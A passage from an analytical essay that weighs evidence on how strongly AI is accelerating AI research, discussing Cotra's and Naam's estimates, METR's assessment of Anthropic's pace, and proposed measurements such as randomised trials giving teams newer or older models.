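Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. A ratio of 0.6 to 0.67 would eventually produce that speedup. The September figure of 0.56 gives a factor of 2.3, just below that range.

But this effect takes time to build up. With the September values and λ between 0.5 and 1, algorithms would be improving only 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast 20 months after February 2025. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, the feedback has therefore probably been stronger recently than the September average. This is moderate evidence against Naam's range, but it doesn't show that the ratio has passed 1.

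Forecasters' record is another reason to distrust low estimates of the feedback. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, which proved too low. However, one year's underestimate does not show how strong the feedback is.

Several doubts about METR's assessment also apply to any calibration based on it. Infobae notes METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change since then. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, who objected that the public evidence lacked rigour or attributed Anthropic's gains to even faster growth in spending on compute. METR's data on training compute are evidence against the second objection, but they don't settle whether compute used for experiments explains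 the gains.

More precise figures for Anthropic's pace wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that no leading laboratory has held its staff and compute fixed.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Laboratories could settle some of this from their own accounts, which would show whether running AI takes closer to a tenth or half of research spending. That difference alone could decide between Naam's range and a ratio near the threshold. Total research spending, adjusted for changing prices, would show how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, because current estimates of algorithmic progress depend on guesses about it.

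Measuring efficiency gains at several training scales would show how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Laboratories could test existing methods this way by training small, medium and large models with both old and new algorithms.

The best test of whether researchers can replace experiments would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but some teams would then get less than their managers think they need. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even easier option would be to ask a laboratory's managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they answered 1.2, 1.3 and 1.8 times, researchers and compute would be complements, because the joint gain is larger than 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56. But these answers would be opinions, with the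 same weaknesses as self-reported uplift.

Cotra and her critics agree that better data is needed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her call for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence" and a sceptic's complaint that METR's report leaves out too much.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to estimate the least certain factor, the effect of extra capability. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare their research. If the models were one point apart, the threshold would be a 15 percent difference, which would be hard to detect because research varies so much. With models five points apart, the threshold would be slightly more than a doubling of research effort, which a trial of reasonable size could detect or rule out.
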